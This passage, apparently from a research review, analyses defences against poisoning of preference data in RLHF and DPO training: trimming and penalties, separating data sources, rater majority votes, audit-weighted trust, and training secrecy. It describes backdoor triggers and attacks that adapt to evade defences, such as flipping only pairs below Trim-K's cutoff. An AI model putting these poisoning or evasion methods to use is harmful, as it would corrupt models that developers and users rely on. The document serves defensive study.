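Against the smaller attacks that outsiders might manage, the defence can do more damage than the poison. Yang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on samples of 6,000 pairs from three public datasets. When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, every method with the penalty produced a policy at least twice as far from the honest policy as undefended DPO did. The penalty gave a clear benefit on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped 20% or more. However, KL divergence measures only distance, and a policy that stays close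 to its reference model may be less harmful than one that is equally far from the honest policy but has moved towards the attacker's target.

The guarantee applies only to log-linear policies. In a preliminary test on a neural policy with eight hidden units, trimming alone again made a 30% targeted attack more harmful (0.297, compared with 0.213 for ordinary DPO), but trimming with the penalty helped (0.115).

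### Keeping each stage's data apart

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest training the language model and the reward model on data from different sources, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model. An attacker who can poison only one source can then either make the language model write the planted answers or make the reward model favour them, but not both.

In their only test of this, they used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned model's answers, but did not train the language model on the reward model's choices. That training would probably have made the defence look better, because each round would have started with fewer planted answers.

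Their 24 attacks give a rough idea of how much poison each stage needs. With one exception, the attacks succeeded only if the reward model ranked the attacker's answer above the original winner in at least 82.8% of pairs, more often than clean reward models did. All 24 attacks poisoned both stages, so the threshold might differ if only one were poisoned.

Rando and Tramèr's work supports the idea, since a backdoor they planted only in the instruction data almost disappeared after PPO with a clean reward model. But separation gives much less protection under DPO, which trains the policy directly on the poisoned pairs. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, flipping 2% of the preference labels was enough for a fully successful backdoor even though the instruction data were clean.

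### Spreading the work among more raters

Wu and colleagues recommend hiring many annotators who each label a small part of the data, and taking a majority vote on every pair. They did not test this, but the benefit is easy to calculate. If 5% of annotators are dishonest and each pair gets one label, they supply 5% of the labels. With three annotators per pair, they form a majority on only 0.7% of pairs, and with five, on 0.1%.

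Majority voting protects less well where honest raters disagree. One dishonest rater in a group of three decides the result whenever the other two split. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and at that rate the other two would split about 27% of the time. Three votes per pair also cost three times as much as one.

### Why votes alone may not be enough

A majority vote fails when most of the people who rate a subject are dishonest. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue that no other way of combining the votes can succeed in that case.

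Suppose five people compare answers A and B about a small firm. Three always vote for B and two for A. Perhaps A is better and the three are lying, or B is better and the two are lying. The votes are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only votes must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. More votes from the same people do not help, and a good record on other subjects does not either, since a rater may be honest about arithmetic and dishonest about this firm. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that a learner without outside checks, which they call audits, will in the worst case keep making errors at a constant rate.

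Their formal proof has a gap. It is supposed to describe two situations with a dishonest majority and identical votes, but it gives the dishonest raters the same scores in both. In the second situation those scores are correct, so all the raters agree and an observer could tell the two situations apart. The five-rater example avoids this problem, but the majority is honest in one of its two cases.

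A developer who is sure that honest raters are in the majority on every subject can therefore ignore the argument and trust the majority. That may be reasonable for popular subjects, but it is much less reasonable for a subject with ten votes in the whole dataset. Developers also have information besides votes. They can look up a claim, run a program, or compare an answer with a strong language model's answer. These are all audits in Ghasemi and Crowley's sense, so this objection makes audits seem easier but doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

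A more basic objection is that many preference questions have no correct answer. An auditor can check the founding date of a museum, but not whether a reply is too warm. The theorem assumes a true reward independent of the raters, so it is of little use for matters of taste.

### How audits could work

In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) had earlier proposed using a few checks to decide which raters to trust. Every rater starts with the same weight. When the learner checks a case, it multiplies each rater's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the difference between the rater's score and the correct one, and η sets the severity of the adjustment.

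For example, suppose η is 1, honest raters are off by 0.1 on average, and dishonest ones are off by 0.6. Each check then reduces a dishonest rater's weight, relative to an honest one's, by about 39%. If 80% of the raters are dishonest, their combined share of the weight falls from 80% to under 3% after ten checks. This works despite the dishonest majority because the weights depend on the checks, not on the other raters.

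Giving each rater a single overall weight doesn't account for someone who is honest on most subjects but lies on one. The later method therefore learns how much to trust each rater on each subject. In simulations where 80% of raters were dishonest, it recovered the right answers, while taking the median score did worse than plain averaging.

A defence that uses audits to learn which votes are honest needs audits that are right more often than chance and that cover the disputed subject. The patterns of honesty must also be simple enough to learn from the audits available. If a company checks 1% of votes at random and 0.1% of votes concern the disputed subject, it will get on average one relevant check per 100,000 votes. It would do better to aim its checks at subjects with few voters. It would also have to link votes from the same person, which is harder after it has removed user IDs. The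 mathematical guarantees cover much simpler learners than a language model.

### Attackers who know the defence

Wu et al., Wang et al. and Shi et al. did not test attackers who adapted their methods to evade a defence. Their results may therefore overstate how well the defences work, although the label-flipping attacks still did well.

Yang and colleagues' guarantee holds for any K flips, including flips by someone who knows the developer uses Trim-K. But they did not run such an attack, which would be easy to plan. An attacker with the data and the features could calculate the same ranking and flip only pairs below the cutoff. In the main experiment, Trim-K would then discard 48,000 honest labels and keep all 48,000 false ones, raising the share of false labels from 30% to 43%.

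Ghasemi and Crowley's earlier paper includes a theorem about raters who adapt. If audits are right on average and have noise of size σ, a rater who shifts scores by more than 2σ quickly loses influence, so a dishonest rater has to lie less to remain trusted. The theorem assumes that raters cannot recognise the audits, since a rater who recognised them would answer them honestly and lie everywhere else.

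The clearest tests of attackers who adapt come from leaderboards, where Min and colleagues' attacker avoided most detection by casting some votes normally.

### What an attacker loses when a developer keeps secrets

A developer can also try to protect a model by keeping details of its training secret. The experiments suggest that this would hinder some attackers, but the effect depends on which details the developer withholds.

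| What the developer withholds | Relevant evidence | What the attacker probably loses |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Wu and colleagues' attack worked about equally well with a smaller substitute network; Dutta and colleagues' kept more than half of its advantage with the wrong model | Little in most attacks, but perhaps much of the advantage of choosing pairs for DPO with the exact model |
| Dataset | In tests by Wang and colleagues, random flips added 10 tokens to the average answer, RankPoison added 23, and a version without its safety filter added 53; Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack needed 1% of the pairs instead of 4% | A factor of about two to five in strength or budget, in attacks that depend on choosing the right pairs |
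| Whether prompts are reused | No experiment varies the attacker's knowledge of this | The ability to tell whether planting a trigger is worth the effort |
| Update schedule | No experiment on preference data varies this | The ability to time votes |

The figures for the dataset overstate what secrecy would achieve in practice. Only someone who can change any row benefits fully from knowing which rows to change, and that person can usually read the file already. A hired annotator sees only the assigned pairs and cannot pick others, even with a copy of the whole dataset. Secrecy probably matters most against outsiders who add their own pairs or votes, because the data would show them which subjects have few honest votes. However, they can often guess this without the data if the subject is obscure, such as a small museum or an invented animal.

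Whether a developer uses fresh prompts or reuses old ones matters more than whether it keeps that choice secret. Fresh prompts would probably block Rando and Tramèr's backdoor even if the developer announced that it was using them. A developer that reused old prompts would still be vulnerable if it hid the fact.

Hiding the update schedule could help because clean data weaken a backdoor more when they come after the poison than when they are mixed in with it. An attacker who knew when the company would stop collecting votes could therefore vote just before then. Without that date, the attacker would have to spread the votes out or keep repeating them. But users can see when new versions come out and may work out the schedule.

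Secrecy about training does little against attacks that need no inside information, such as the user attack that Hillel and colleagues describe. It also offers no protection from a malicious training platform, which receives all the data.

### What outside researchers lose

Closed data would make it much harder for outsiders to find weaknesses and test defences. All the tests of defences on language models described above used public preference datasets. Wu and colleagues could explain why 90 flips were so effective because they could see how often responses were repeated in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Researchers used LMArena's released votes to discover that removing two could change which model ranked first. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned reward models, which let others study how a trigger works inside one.

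If developers published nothing, only their own staff could test defences, and the public would have to rely on companies that say almost nothing about how they screen votes. That seems a serious drawback when secrecy would make some attacks only a few times weaker or more expensive and leave many others unaffected.

A developer could reduce this conflict by publishing a dataset after training on it. An attacker could no longer use the dataset to plan an attack on that model, though it might help them attack the next model if the developer collects similar data. Which future questions will be audits and when the next collection period ends are worth keeping secret for longer, because a dishonest rater could use both and outsiders don't need either to study the dataset.
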